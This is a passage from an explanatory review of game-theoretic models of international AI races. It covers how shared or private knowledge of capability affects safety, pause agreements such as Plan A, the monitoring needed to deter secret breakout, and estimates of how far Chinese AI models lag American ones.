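When two teams know each other's capability, the leader can add safety only until the laggard is tempted to overtake it. If the leader is ahead by 0.45 and chooses a safety of 0.5, the laggard would have to cut its own safety to 0.05 to draw level. Winning that way would be worth 0.05 to the laggard, the same as letting the leader win (0.1 × 0.5), so it has no reason to overtake. In general, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. At this example's enmity of 0.9, a lead of 0.9 removes all danger and a lead of 0.09 leaves a 90 percent chance of disaster.

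If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams cut corners because they expect to be behind, and strong teams are more careful. The stronger team still wins, so most of the danger comes from races in which both teams are weak.

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) treats this race as an extreme case of a more general model. Its formulas give the following chances of disaster when enmity is 0.9 and each team's capability is equally likely to be any value from 0 to a maximum.

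| Maximum capability | Neither team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Both teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44% | 65% | 63% |
| 2 | 0% | 30% | 38% |
| 3 | 0% | 13% | 27% |

Only the middle case involves private information. When neither team knows either team's capability, the uncertainty is shared. The race is safest in this case because a team that can't tell whether it is ahead or behind doesn't know whether cutting corners would change the result.

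When capabilities vary widely, a race is more dangerous if the teams know each other's capabilities than if each knows only its own. The main danger is a near tie when capabilities are public, and two very weak teams when they are private. Doubling the maximum capability makes a near tie about half as likely but makes two very weak teams only a quarter as likely, so the danger falls more slowly when capabilities are public. This is the best-known result of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, and an example of what Bostrom calls an information hazard, which is harm from spreading true information.

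### When the better performer can lose

In a real race, luck matters too. Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore let the team with the worse performance win some of the time. In their model, two states race to build a dangerous military technology, and a state's chance of winning is

1 ÷ (1 + e^(−m × lead in performance))

The number m measures how decisive the race is. A lead of 0.1 gives a 57 percent chance of winning when m is 3, a 65 percent chance when m is 6, and almost certain victory when m is very large, as in the earlier model.

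If both states know both capabilities and enmity is again 0.9, solving the model gives these chances of disaster:

| Leader's lead in capability | Decisiveness of 3 | Decisiveness of 6 | Better performer always wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 63% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 17% | 46% | 44% |
| 1 | 9% | 10% | 0% |

When rivals learn that they are tied, the race becomes more dangerous because a small cut in safety could win it. When they learn that the gap is wide, the race becomes safer, though in these examples mostly because the leader takes more care. At a decisiveness of 6, the leader's safety rises from 0.37 in a tie to 1 when it leads by 1. The laggard's safety falls slightly, to 0.30, but it wins only 15 percent of the time.

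The balance of these effects determines whether public knowledge is better than private information. With an enmity of 0.9 and a maximum capability of 1.44, Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public knowledge is more dangerous when decisiveness is above about 6 and safer when it is below. At that threshold, a state in an even race could raise its chance of winning from 50 to 65 percent by accepting another 10 percentage points of disaster risk.

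As a race becomes less decisive, states that know they are close in capability gain much less by cutting corners, so they become careful faster than states with private information do. Weak and reckless states also win more often when luck matters, which adds to the danger. In this model, knowing nothing, even about one's own capability, is never more dangerous than having private information.

Nobody can measure the decisiveness of a real race directly. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect it to be high when a new technology improves on an existing one and low when researchers still have to search for an idea that works. By that reasoning, a race to build larger versions of known AI systems would be more decisive than one that depends on an unknown breakthrough. Decisiveness can change during a race. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons.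 By 1942 the uncertainty had narrowed enough for the United States to forecast when it could have a bomb.

The results also depend on who can cause a disaster. In the basic model, only the winner can. If the loser's carelessness counts as much as the winner's, each team benefits less from its own caution. This would raise the risk in the first table from zero to 39 percent when neither team knows any capability and the maximum is 2.

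Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their theory with the missile race of the 1950s. The Soviet premier Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force thought the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States responded with a rapid build-up. By 1961 it had 40 long-range missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Public knowledge of the true numbers might have slowed this race, but the case doesn't fit the model well. The Americans were badly wrong about their rival, partly because of its boasts, whereas states in the model can't bluff and have accurate beliefs about the range of possible capabilities.

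The claim that wide gaps are reassuring also has limits. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, presents a model in which a laggard won't use a risky technology before catching up if the laggard is not very capable or the rivals are only moderately hostile. Emery-Xu and colleagues report that in work by the same three researchers, a larger gap raises the risk when enmity is high.

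### Warnings that reveal progress

In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, a state can't choose what its rival learns, but AI companies often can. Even a company's warning about danger may reveal how advanced it is. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic announced that an unreleased model had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. OpenAI's chief executive later called Anthropic's presentation "fear-based marketing".

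*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a laboratory that privately knows its own progress and may have proof of a dangerous capability. If it publishes the proof, others can protect themselves, but a rival may conclude that the laboratory is advanced and speed up its own research. An advanced laboratory is hurt more when a rival speeds up because it has a more valuable lead to lose. Advanced laboratories therefore withhold warnings more often, and a sensible rival takes this into account.

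Suppose 60 percent of laboratories with such proof are advanced, and the rival wants to accelerate only if it thinks the chance is at least 50 percent. Pursuit costs an advanced laboratory 2 and a less advanced one 1, and preparing a warning costs anything from 0 to 5. Ding's formulas then give these results, depending on what a laboratory gains by warning:

| Gain from warning | Advanced laboratories that warn | Less advanced laboratories that warn | Chance that a warning makes the rival accelerate |
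|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 15% | 25% |
| 2 | 20% | 30% | 50% |

If the rival accelerated after every warning, so many advanced laboratories would stay silent that accelerating would no longer be worthwhile. The rival therefore accelerates after only some warnings. Doubling the gain, perhaps with a subsidy, doubles both the number of warnings and the chance that each one leads the rival to accelerate. The rival then accelerates four times as often, even though it still thinks a laboratory that warns has a 50 percent chance of being advanced.

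Ding shows that voluntary warnings still lower the overall risk of an accident if a laboratory's only reason to warn is to reduce the risk of an accident that would also hurt it. The laboratory would not warn if the drawbacks of warning and pursuit outweighed the protection. But a subsidy can lead it to issue warnings that do more harm than good.

### Whether a leading state would use its advantage

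*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers private information about intentions instead of capability. Other countries may fear that the United States will use powerful AI to gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lasting ability to get its way in every kind of contest. If they think the United States would use that advantage to threaten their survival, they may launch a preventive attack.

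Patell and Guest model this with a series of signalling games. The United States is either restrained or aggressive, and only it knows which. It sends a signal, and its rival then attacks or waits. If the rival waits, the United States gains the advantage and decides whether to exploit it.

Suppose each side would lose 20 in a war, and domination is worth 100 to an aggressive United States but nothing to a restrained one. Spending money to show goodwill doesn't reassure the rival, because an aggressive United States would be willing to spend more than a restrained one. The restrained type would spend up to 20 to avoid a war, whereas the aggressive type would spend up to 120, because peace also gives it the chance to dominate.

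A promise is more likely to work if the penalty for breaking it is large. If the penalty is at least 100, even an aggressive United States will keep its promise. The rival is then safe without learning which type it faces, so the promise solves a commitment problem rather than revealing private information.

A penalty that large is hard to find. American voters may not punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary, and other countries may have little power over a state with a decisive advantage. A sum of money that seems huge today might be trivial to an economy transformed by AI. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could keep many of its AI chips in another country and use them remotely, so that the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise. They admit that an aggressive United States might take the chips back by force.

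Intentions can also change. Suppose a rival is 90 percent sure that American leaders are restrained today but thinks a restrained government has a 10 percent chance each year of becoming aggressive. The rival can then be only 53 percent confident that the United States will still be restrained in five years. Being certain that the current leaders are restrained would raise that figure only to 59 percent. Patell and Guest add that the prospect of such power could itself make leaders more aggressive.

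However, the rival may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, which makes it easier to reassure. Suppose the rival would lose 100 if it were dominated and 20 if it went to war. If it is certain that the United States will gain the advantage, it attacks when it thinks the United States is more than 20 percent likely to be aggressive. If it thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the advantage is possible, and a 60 percent chance that the United States would get it first if so, it attacks only when it thinks the United States is more than 67 percent likely to be aggressive. The United States then needs to remove much less of the rival's suspicion. The rival may also expect to catch up eventually, in which case American restraint only has to last until then.

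This doubt helps prevent an attack, but it may fade as AI improves. If the rival becomes surer that a decisive advantage is possible, a level of trust that used to be enough may no longer prevent an attack. Attempts to reassure the rival could speed this up. Patell and Guest warn that new oversight rules for secret AI weapons might suggest that such weapons are coming, much as a safety warning can reveal a laboratory's progress.

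### Whether a rival would ever stop

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that raise the risk of a shared disaster as they develop a technology. Both progress at the same known speed, and each decides when to stop for good. Each firm may be unsure whether its rival has stopped and whether that rival is the type that never stops.

If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, and both know they are rational, neither races beyond a certain point. If they find out too slowly, endless racing can become self-enforcing, because a firm that stops can't expect its rival to follow in time. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) also includes a delay, but it affects when rivals see a firm's internal capabilities.

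When Fudenberg and Koh add the type of firm that never stops, low trust always leads to endless racing, while at intermediate levels of trust the firms may race forever or stop at once. Faster detection can then make matters worse, because it lets a firm wait for proof that its rival has stopped instead of stopping first, and if both wait, neither stops. Stopping first becomes worthwhile again only when detection is fast enough.

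### Races without private information

Other prominent models of AI races contain no private information, so they can't show directly whether revealing a rival's secrets would help. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), published by the research organisation RAND, models two identical countries with the same information and the same view of the risks. In the model, exactly one country will develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. Each country chooses a normal or an accelerated pace, and if either accelerates, both face the added danger.

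Suppose arriving first is worth 100 and arriving second is worth 40. A country at the normal pace has a 30 percent chance of beating one that accelerates. Accelerating alone raises a country's chance of being first from 50 to 70 percent, which is worth 0.2 × 60 = 12. If the added danger lowers each country's expected payoff by less than 12, the race is a prisoner's dilemma, and both accelerate even though both would prefer mutual restraint. If it lowers the payoff by more than 12, mutual restraint is stable, but so is mutual acceleration, because a country that expects its rival to accelerate will do the same.

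In a longer version of the model, AGI may arrive in any round, and countries also benefit from AI before then. Suppose the added danger amounts to a loss of 10 and each country sticks to one pace. If AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving each round, mutual restraint is stable when it gives a country at least 0.22 more benefit per round than accelerating alone. If the chance is 50 percent, the difference must be at least 2. Cooperation is therefore harder when AGI seems close. In this example, it also requires restraint to be more beneficial in the short run, which may be unrealistic.

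Abraham and colleagues recommend verification so that each country can see whether the other is cooperating. But their model doesn't include doubts about a rival's capability, and they leave private information to future work.

Another RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), models the United States and China in a series of games. In the simplest, mutual cooperation would produce the most economic growth, but both countries choose sabotage. Root then adds other features, none of which is private information. Powerful new weapons, repeated play and the possibility of pre-emptive strikes each make the rivalry less stable. Cooperation becomes possible when Root includes shared dangers that build up over time, such as misuse or loss of control.

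In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) ask when it would be in two states' interest to pause development of superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds people at almost all economically relevant tasks. They assume that a state that races and wins has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, while one that pauses to maximise safety causes none. The 15 percent is a rough figure based on surveys of experts, who disagree widely.

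The states in this model know how far apart they are, but neither knows how much capability superintelligence requires, or whether anyone can build it. This is shared uncertainty, and more of it makes a pause easier to sustain. For two equally capable states, the formulas give these thresholds for the cost of a catastrophe, as a multiple of the value of a safe win:

| Situation | A mutual pause is stable above | Each state pauses whatever the other does above |
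|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, low uncertainty | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Winner takes all, higher uncertainty | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Loser keeps 30% of the prize, low uncertainty | 0.8 | 5.9 |

Between the two thresholds, each state will pause if it expects the other to do so, but both may still race out of mistrust.

When the capability gap is known, the leader may be willing to pause while the laggard races. Suppose uncertainty is low, the winner takes all, and the leader would win 88 percent of the time if both states made the same choice. The laggard can raise its chance of winning from 12 to 38 percent by racing while the leader pauses. If a catastrophe would be between about 1.4 and 3.6 times as bad as a safe win is good, the leader pauses and the laggard races. This resembles Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, where a wide gap reassures the leader more than the laggard.

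In the model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a more severe catastrophe widens the range of conditions in which states race even though they expect to lose by it. This seems to contradict the idea that fear of catastrophe encourages a pause. But the range could widen without adding any races, because some races that used to be worthwhile now have a negative expected value. The model also assumes that the winner gets nearly everything, which leaves little reason to wait.

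Roussel and colleagues conjecture that a pause would be easier to sustain if states were less sure how far ahead or behind they were. They base this on Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's result, which Emery-Xu and colleagues found to hold only in highly decisive races, above a decisiveness of about 6. In the table, the low level of uncertainty corresponds to a decisiveness of 10 and the higher level to 5, so the conjecture could be right at one level and wrong at the other, though the threshold would probably be different in a model with a more harmful catastrophe.

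## A pause agreement when AI breakout time is unknown

Two countries that both want to pause AI development still each need to know they could respond in time if the other secretly resumed. Gan models how much monitoring this takes, how much the two countries would pay for it and how long the pause could last. In the model, both countries know how quickly a cheater could break out, so it is a useful baseline for seeing what changes when one or both don't know.

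### Plan A

Gan presents the model as a test for Plan A, the proposal in *AI 2040* (2026) by the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters. *AI 2040* is a year-by-year scenario of what the group thinks governments should do, rather than a prediction. In it, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. The group thinks superintelligence would otherwise have arrived in 2030, and the agreement delays it until 2040. In the early 2030s, the two governments let AI improve under a ceiling that rises at the same rate for both. They pause in 2035, when AI reaches the level of top human experts, and resume in 2040.

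The two governments don't trust each other, so much of the plan is about verification. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), they would jointly control the supply of new AI chips, track down existing ones and move nearly all of them to licensed data centres that the other side can inspect. The AI Futures Project estimates that this would account for 98.5 percent of existing chips, and that a country that hid the rest would need more than a decade to turn them into a decisive advantage.

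Under the plan described in *a short summary of ai 2040 plan a*, all AI research would be public, so each country could see what the other was doing. The plan also includes a way to destroy computing power if the deal collapses. China would build its new data centres in Canada and the United States would build its own in Mongolia. Each country would then destroy its chips rather than let its rival seize them.

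The project aims for a temporary delay because arms treaties tend to collapse eventually, and a hidden AI project would come closer to success every year. Better chips and algorithms would also reduce the amount of hardware a cheater had to hide.

Yet the scenario adds a great deal of computing power while the deal is in force. In *Plan A*, a post suggesting further research on the proposal, Larsen (2026) cites Tom Davidson's objection that this is "dry tinder". If the deal broke down, the new computing power could quickly be used to make AI more capable. In Gan's model, growing computing power can also undermine a pause while both countries are still complying.

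### Why the time to respond shrinks

In Gan's main example, one country is six months behind the other when the pause begins. Both stop research that makes their AI more capable but continue safety research. If the follower secretly resumes, it needs 12 months to reach the level at which the leader paused. That is twice its original lag because 81 percent of its earlier progress came from copying the leader, and there is less left to copy as it catches up. Gan took the lag and the 12-month catch-up time from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), where they are judgments rather than measurements.

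Computing power doubles every six months in the model, even during the pause, so it quadruples in a year. With four times the computing power, a secret programme could do research twice as fast. The follower is still as far behind as before, but if it starts cheating after 12 months, it needs only 8.6 months to catch up.

The leader in the main example can restart its own programme immediately, so the response window, measured from when the cheating starts, equals the follower's breakout time.

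### What each country would pay for monitoring

Each country in the example values survival at 1 and full strategic control of AI at 4. If both pause or both race, each expects half of the control. The chance of avoiding a catastrophe is 90 percent if neither country develops AI further, 80 percent if one does and 60 percent if both do. Developing AI lowers a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing lowers it by 0.2.

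| Outcome for a country | Calculation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both countries pause | 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| It breaks out and its rival doesn't respond | 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both countries race | 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It waits while its rival breaks out | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

Each country gains 1.5 if both pause instead of racing. Without monitoring, however, they are in a prisoner's dilemma, so both race.

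The countries can agree to monitor each other at a rate of m, the expected number of discoveries per month while one of them is cheating. If m is 0.05, discovery would take 20 months on average. Each country pays 27 × m in advance.

If monitoring uncovers a breakout within the response window of w months, the other country restarts its programme and both end up with the race payoff of 1.0. The chance that a cheater escapes discovery for that long is e^(−mw). Successful cheating is worth 2.2 more than a race, while compliance is worth 1.5 more for certain. A country therefore complies if its chance of escape is no more than 1.5 ÷ 2.2, or 68 percent. Solving for m gives

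required monitoring rate = 0.383 ÷ w

where 0.383 is the natural logarithm of 2.2 ÷ 1.5.

At the start of the pause, the response window w is 12 months, so a rate of 0.0319 is enough to deter cheating. This rate reduces each country's gain of 1.5 by 0.86. Neither country would give up more than 1.5, so the highest rate they would accept is 1.5 ÷ 27, or 0.0556. That rate deters cheating only if the response window is at least 0.383 ÷ 0.0556 = 6.89 months, which Gan calls the critical window.

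| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Monitoring rate needed | Cost to each country | What remains of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.0319 | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.0374 | 1.01 | 0.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.0445 | 1.20 | 0.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.0539 | 1.46 | 0.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.0667 | 1.80 | None |

The response window becomes shorter than the critical window at month 18.9. After that, monitoring could still deter cheating, but both countries would rather race than pay for the monitoring.

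The date when the countries stop paying for monitoring depends heavily on the inputs. If monitoring cost half as much, they would pay for it until month 31.8, close to the end of the 36-month pause in the example. If it cost twice as much, they would never start. They would stop at month 10.9 if the leader needed two months to restart, or if computing power doubled every three months instead of six. A verified promise by the follower to match the leader's safety research would make the pause safer, so both countries would pay for longer, until month 25.5.

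Monitoring can deter cheating even if it would probably fail to discover a breakout in time. At the start of the pause, a monitoring rate of 0.0319 gives the leader only a 32 percent chance of discovering one in time, but this is just enough to make cheating worse for the follower than complying. Raising the chance to at least 50 percent would cost a government 1.56, more than the pause is worth to it. Officials who are unsure how their rival weighs these payoffs may well insist on that extra protection, and the deal would then fail on the first day.

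### Rivals that are nearly equal

A follower with more computing power of its own depends less on copying, and its research doesn't slow down as it approaches the leader. In each of these cases from Gan, the follower starts six months behind:

| Share of the follower's progress that comes from copying | Breakout time at the start (months) | Last month in which both countries would pay |
|---|---|---|
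| 81% (main example) | 12.0 | 18.9 |
| 61% | 9.1 | 8.0 |
| 41% | 7.6 | 2.5 |
| None, with as much computing power as the leader | 4.4 | Never |

Halving the cost of monitoring would lower the critical window to 3.45 months, and a pause could then begin even in the last case. Lower monitoring costs can therefore make an agreement possible between two sides that are nearly equal.

If the countries begin with equally capable AI, a cheater moves ahead at once, so under the original definition the other has no time to respond. Gan therefore asks how large a lead would be decisive. If six months of full-speed progress were enough, the countries could not reach an agreement. If 12 months were needed, they would pay for monitoring until month 12.4, and if 18 were needed, until month 22.8.

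The main example also depends on what counts as decisive. A follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the frozen leader, but if the leader restarts when the pause ends, the leader is still first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The follower's breakout is worth 3.2 only if it can do something important with a temporary lead. If all that matters is building that AI first, Gan's follower has no reason to break out, and the shrinking response window is much less worrying.

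### How well the test fits Plan A

Plan A's pause would last 60 months, more than three times as long as the pause in Gan's main example could last. But comparing them directly is misleading because the two pauses differ in other ways.

In Gan's model, the follower can secretly restart its whole programme. Under Plan A, inspectors would watch nearly all of its chips, so a secret programme would have to run on the few they had missed. Gan does not model this case, but the equations can be adapted to it. Suppose the follower has as much computing power as the leader, hides 1.5 percent of it and can't add to the hidden stock. It would need about 16 months to make up a six-month lag if it could copy the leader as quickly as in the main example, and about 41 months if it could copy nothing. Neither figure would shrink during the pause, because the hidden stock would not grow. Plan A's public research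 would make copying easier, which makes the lower figure more plausible.

Gan's pause also begins much earlier, when AI can automate machine learning engineering. Plan A would let AI reach the level of top human experts first. The AI Futures Project thinks that without restrictions, AI would go from outperforming top experts to superintelligence in only two months. If a country could secretly make that advance in two months, deterring it would require a monitoring rate of 0.19 and cost 5.2, far more than the gain of 1.5. A programme with few chips would take longer, but a stolen model would give it a head start. This is one reason the project opposes publishing the trained models themselves.

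Plan A therefore depends much more on keeping chips in inspected sites than on the average breakout time of a country that can use its hardware freely. If a government openly seized the inspected data centres, its rival would find out almost immediately, and the outcome would depend on whether the rival could respond within weeks.

### When the threat to restart fails

Monitoring deters cheating in Gan's model only because a country that discovers a breakout would rather race (1.0) than keep waiting (0.6). If a race is dangerous enough, the country would rather wait. The follower could then cheat, expecting that the leader would not dare to respond, even though both countries might agree that racing would be terrible.

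The payoffs in the main example assume that a race has a 40 percent chance of catastrophe. In Gan's simulation of AI development, which uses the AI Futures Project's estimates of the danger, the chance is 80 percent for a race begun at the start of the pause. At that level of risk, the leader would keep waiting even after discovering a breakout, so no amount of monitoring would deter the follower. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race less dangerous, and after 6.1 months the leader's threat to race becomes credible. By month 10.4, monitoring has become too expensive, so Gan's agreement could hold for only about four months between those points.

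A lower risk of catastrophe doesn't solve the problem. In a version where a race carries a 28 percent chance of catastrophe, the threat to restart is credible from the beginning, but avoiding the race is worth less to both countries, so they would stop paying for monitoring almost at once.

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, use a simpler model in which more danger always makes an agreement more stable. Their report is about AI chips with built-in devices that could prove how a country uses the chips. In the model, cooperation is worth 1 to each side and winning a race is worth 1.5, while losing a race or suffering a catastrophe is worth nothing. If a race has a 10 percent chance of catastrophe, cheating first is worth 1.35 (1.5 × 0.9) times the cheater's chance of winning. The agreement is stable if that chance is below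 1 ÷ 1.35, or 74 percent.

With a one-third chance of catastrophe, cheating would not be worthwhile in this model even if the cheater were certain to win. But Aarne and Petrie assume that the other side always responds to a breakout by racing. That assumption fails in the most dangerous version of Gan's model. The stability of their agreement also depends on how much winning is worth. If it were worth 2 instead of 1.5, the agreement would be stable at a 10 percent risk of catastrophe only if the cheater's chance of winning was below 56 percent.

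### If the follower's breakout time is uncertain

So far, both countries have known the follower's breakout time. The calculation below, which is not in Gan's paper, drops that assumption but keeps Gan's payoffs and monitoring costs. Both countries know that the leader would need 12 months to break out. The follower's breakout time is equally likely to be 8 or 16 months. The leader can restart immediately.

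Suppose neither country knows whether the follower needs 8 months or 16 to break out. The follower then decides whether to cheat based on its average chance of escaping discovery. At a monitoring rate of 0.0326, it has a 77 percent chance of escaping if it needs 8 months and a 59 percent chance if it needs 16. The average is 68 percent, which is just low enough to deter it. This monitoring rate is only slightly higher than the countries would need if they knew the breakout time was 12 months, and the cost is 0.88.

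If only the follower knows its breakout time, a monitoring rate based on an average won't deter a follower that needs 8 months. Its chance of escape is 77 percent, above the 68 percent limit, so it would cheat. To deter it, the countries have to raise the monitoring rate to 0.383 ÷ 8 = 0.0479, which costs each of them 1.29. Both still benefit from the deal, but each country's gain after monitoring costs falls from 0.62 to 0.21.

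A follower that needs 16 months to break out would like to say so, because lighter monitoring would save both countries money. But a follower that needs 8 months would also claim to need 16. If the leader believed that claim and agreed to a monitoring rate of 0.0319, the follower could expect a payoff of 1.84 from cheating, compared with 1.21 from telling the truth and complying under stricter monitoring. Letting the follower choose between strict and relaxed monitoring wouldn't help either, because it would choose relaxed monitoring with either breakout time. Fearon thought private information could cause a war only if states had an incentive to misrepresent it, as the follower does here.

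Suppose the follower's breakout time is now either 6 or 18 months, so the average is still 12. If neither country knows which it is, a monitoring rate of 0.0336 is enough. If only the follower knows, deterring a follower that needs 6 months requires a rate of 0.0638. Monitoring at that rate costs 1.72, more than the 1.5 either country gains from the pause.

The table shows what remains of each country's gain after it pays for monitoring, including cases where both countries know the follower's breakout time.

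| Who knows the follower's breakout time | 8 or 16 months | 6 or 18 months |
|---|---|---|
| Neither country | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Only the follower | 0.21 | No deal at even odds |
| Both, and it is the shorter time | 0.21 | No deal |
| Both, and it is the longer time | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Making the follower's breakout time public would help in some cases and do harm in others. Suppose the time is either 6 or 18 months. If both countries are equally unsure which it is, they can always make a deal. If both learn the truth, they can make a deal only if the time is 18 months. If they both know it is 6 months, the deal fails because of a commitment problem.

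### How much risk the leader would accept

The leader might sign an agreement that it expects a 6-month follower to break, if it thinks its rival probably needs 18 months. Let q be the chance that the follower needs only 6. At a monitoring rate of 0.0319, the leader pays 0.86. It gains 1.5 if the follower complies. If the follower cheats, there is an 83 percent chance that the leader discovers it too late and ends up 0.4 worse off than in a race, an average loss of 0.33. The leader's expected gain is therefore

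1.5 × (1 − q) − 0.33 × q − 0.86

which is positive when q is below about 35 percent.

However, this assumes that the leader keeps to the pause. A monitoring rate of 0.0319 is just enough to deter the leader from cheating when it is sure that the follower is complying. If the follower may be cheating, the leader has more reason to cheat too, because complying could leave it with 0.6. The countries then need more monitoring to deter the leader, and the extra cost makes the agreement less attractive. When q is about 26 percent, the required monitoring rate reaches 0.038, and the cost of monitoring uses up the leader's whole expected gain.

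Above 26 percent, no amount of monitoring makes an agreement possible. If the follower in fact needs 18 months, private information prevents a deal that would have left each country 0.64 better off, because the follower can't prove how slow it is. Below 26 percent, the leader signs, but a follower that needs only 6 months cheats and usually succeeds.

### Whether shared ignorance would last

Two countries that know equally little may not stay that way, because the follower can study its own hardware and run small experiments to find out how fast it could advance. Suppose neither country knows whether the follower needs 6 or 18 months, and they have agreed on a monitoring rate of 0.0336. If the follower discovers that it needs only 6, cheating is worth 0.30 more to it than complying. If it discovers that it needs 18, it keeps complying. When both are equally likely, finding out is worth 0.15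 to the follower. In the model by Gibilisco, Hirsch and Minowa, war was most likely when learning was moderately expensive. Here too, shared uncertainty is a reliable basis for an agreement only if the follower can't cheaply resolve it.

Worst-case planning would also prevent a deal when both sides are uncertain about the breakout time, because the leader would insist on enough monitoring to deter a 6-month breakout, which would cost 1.72.

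The calculation describes a single date, but breakout times shrink as computing power grows, which makes an agreement harder over time. If an 8-month breakout time shrank as quickly as the follower's does in Gan's example, it would fall below the critical window in about five months. An agreement that had been demanding but possible under private information would then become impossible at even odds, without either country cheating.

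The exact thresholds deserve little weight. Gan invented the payoffs and monitoring costs to illustrate the model and says no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control. The model also assumes that monitoring never gives false alarms and that inspectors learn nothing militarily useful. Both assumptions make agreement look easier than it would be. But each country in the model chooses only once. A real pause could come up for renewal many times, and governments that valued future cooperation might comply with less monitoring.

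The gap between shared and private uncertainty depends less on these numbers. Private knowledge makes the agreement more expensive under any payoffs that allow monitoring to deter cheating, as long as the follower's breakout is harder to deter than the leader's. Whether it makes the agreement impossible depends on how short the shortest plausible breakout time is and how confidently the leader can rule it out.

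## What states can observe about a rival's AI progress

A country's AI breakout time depends on its computing power, its methods and unreleased models, and how much AI speeds up further AI research. Other countries can see much of the computing power. Developers know far more than outsiders about their own methods and unreleased models. Nobody, including the companies doing the research, knows how much AI will speed it up. That uncertainty isn't private information in the theory's sense, which covers only what a developer knows and its rivals don't.

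### Data centres, chips and released models

Large data centres need big buildings, heavy power connections and outdoor cooling equipment, so analysts can find them in satellite photographs and estimate their capacity. Only a few companies make the most advanced chips, so the total supply is fairly easy to estimate. Smuggling makes it harder to tell how many chips have reached China.

Once a company releases a model, its rivals can test it. If the company publishes the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), rivals can run the model themselves. In April 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the US government, ran DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated. CAISI found it about as good as a model that OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

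Other estimates of the gap between American and Chinese models vary widely. Epoch AI, a research group, compares models on an index that combines many tests, and CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers a Chinese model released in June. In July the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, which came close to the best public American models in several rankings. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that American policymakers had until then taken comfort in estimates of a lead of six to 12 months. After the announcement, the newsletter Interconnects published a much shorter estimate. Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* reports a still lower one by Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute. By late November, Ahmed's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) warned that the gap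 might be longer after all.

| Estimate | What it covers | How far behind China is |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best models since 2023 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight models since January 2026, many of them Chinese | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 6 months overall, 4 in cyber ability |
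| Interconnects, July 2026 | Kimi K3 | 3 to 5 months |
| Fedasiuk, in Flanders-China | Kimi K3 | Weeks |
| Ahmed, November 2026 | Chinese models in general | Up to 9 months |

Some of these estimates cover different models, but even a single model can look close to the frontier on one test and far behind on another. Kimi K3 ranked first among the models tested for front-end code, according to The Decoder. On the hardest problems in FrontierMath, a mathematics test, it scored about 39 percent, while some American models scored close to 90. When the British and American governments tested its ability to carry out cyberattacks, it scored 32.2 percent, while the top American models averaged 76.2 (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*).

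Percentages can also make the gap look smaller than it is. On easy tests, nearly every good model gets nearly everything right, so the scores can't differ by much. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, puts the gap at around 3 percent. According to Business Today (2026), Stanford University's AI Index found an American lead of 2.7 percent in March 2026 and called the gap "effectively closed".

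CAISI instead compares the odds that each model will solve a task. On its scale, DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260, which means GPT-5.5's odds of solving any given task were about 12 times as high. If DeepSeek V4 solves an easy task 97 percent of the time, GPT-5.5 almost always solves it, a difference of less than three percentage points. If DeepSeek V4 solves a harder task 30 percent of the time, GPT-5.5 solves it about 84 percent of the time.

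Knowing exactly how far Chinese models are behind American ones would not tell a state the breakout time. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) separate what China developed itself from what it got from the United States through smuggled chips, espionage or distillation (training a model on another model's output). They would rather know how large the gap would be if American companies slowed down.

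In Gan's main example, breakout takes twice as long as the gap. If this always held, an eight-month gap would give the leader 16 months to respond, while a three-month gap would give it six, less than Gan's critical window of 6.89 months. Analysts' estimates of the gap therefore differ enough to change whether a pause looks possible.

### What developers keep to themselves

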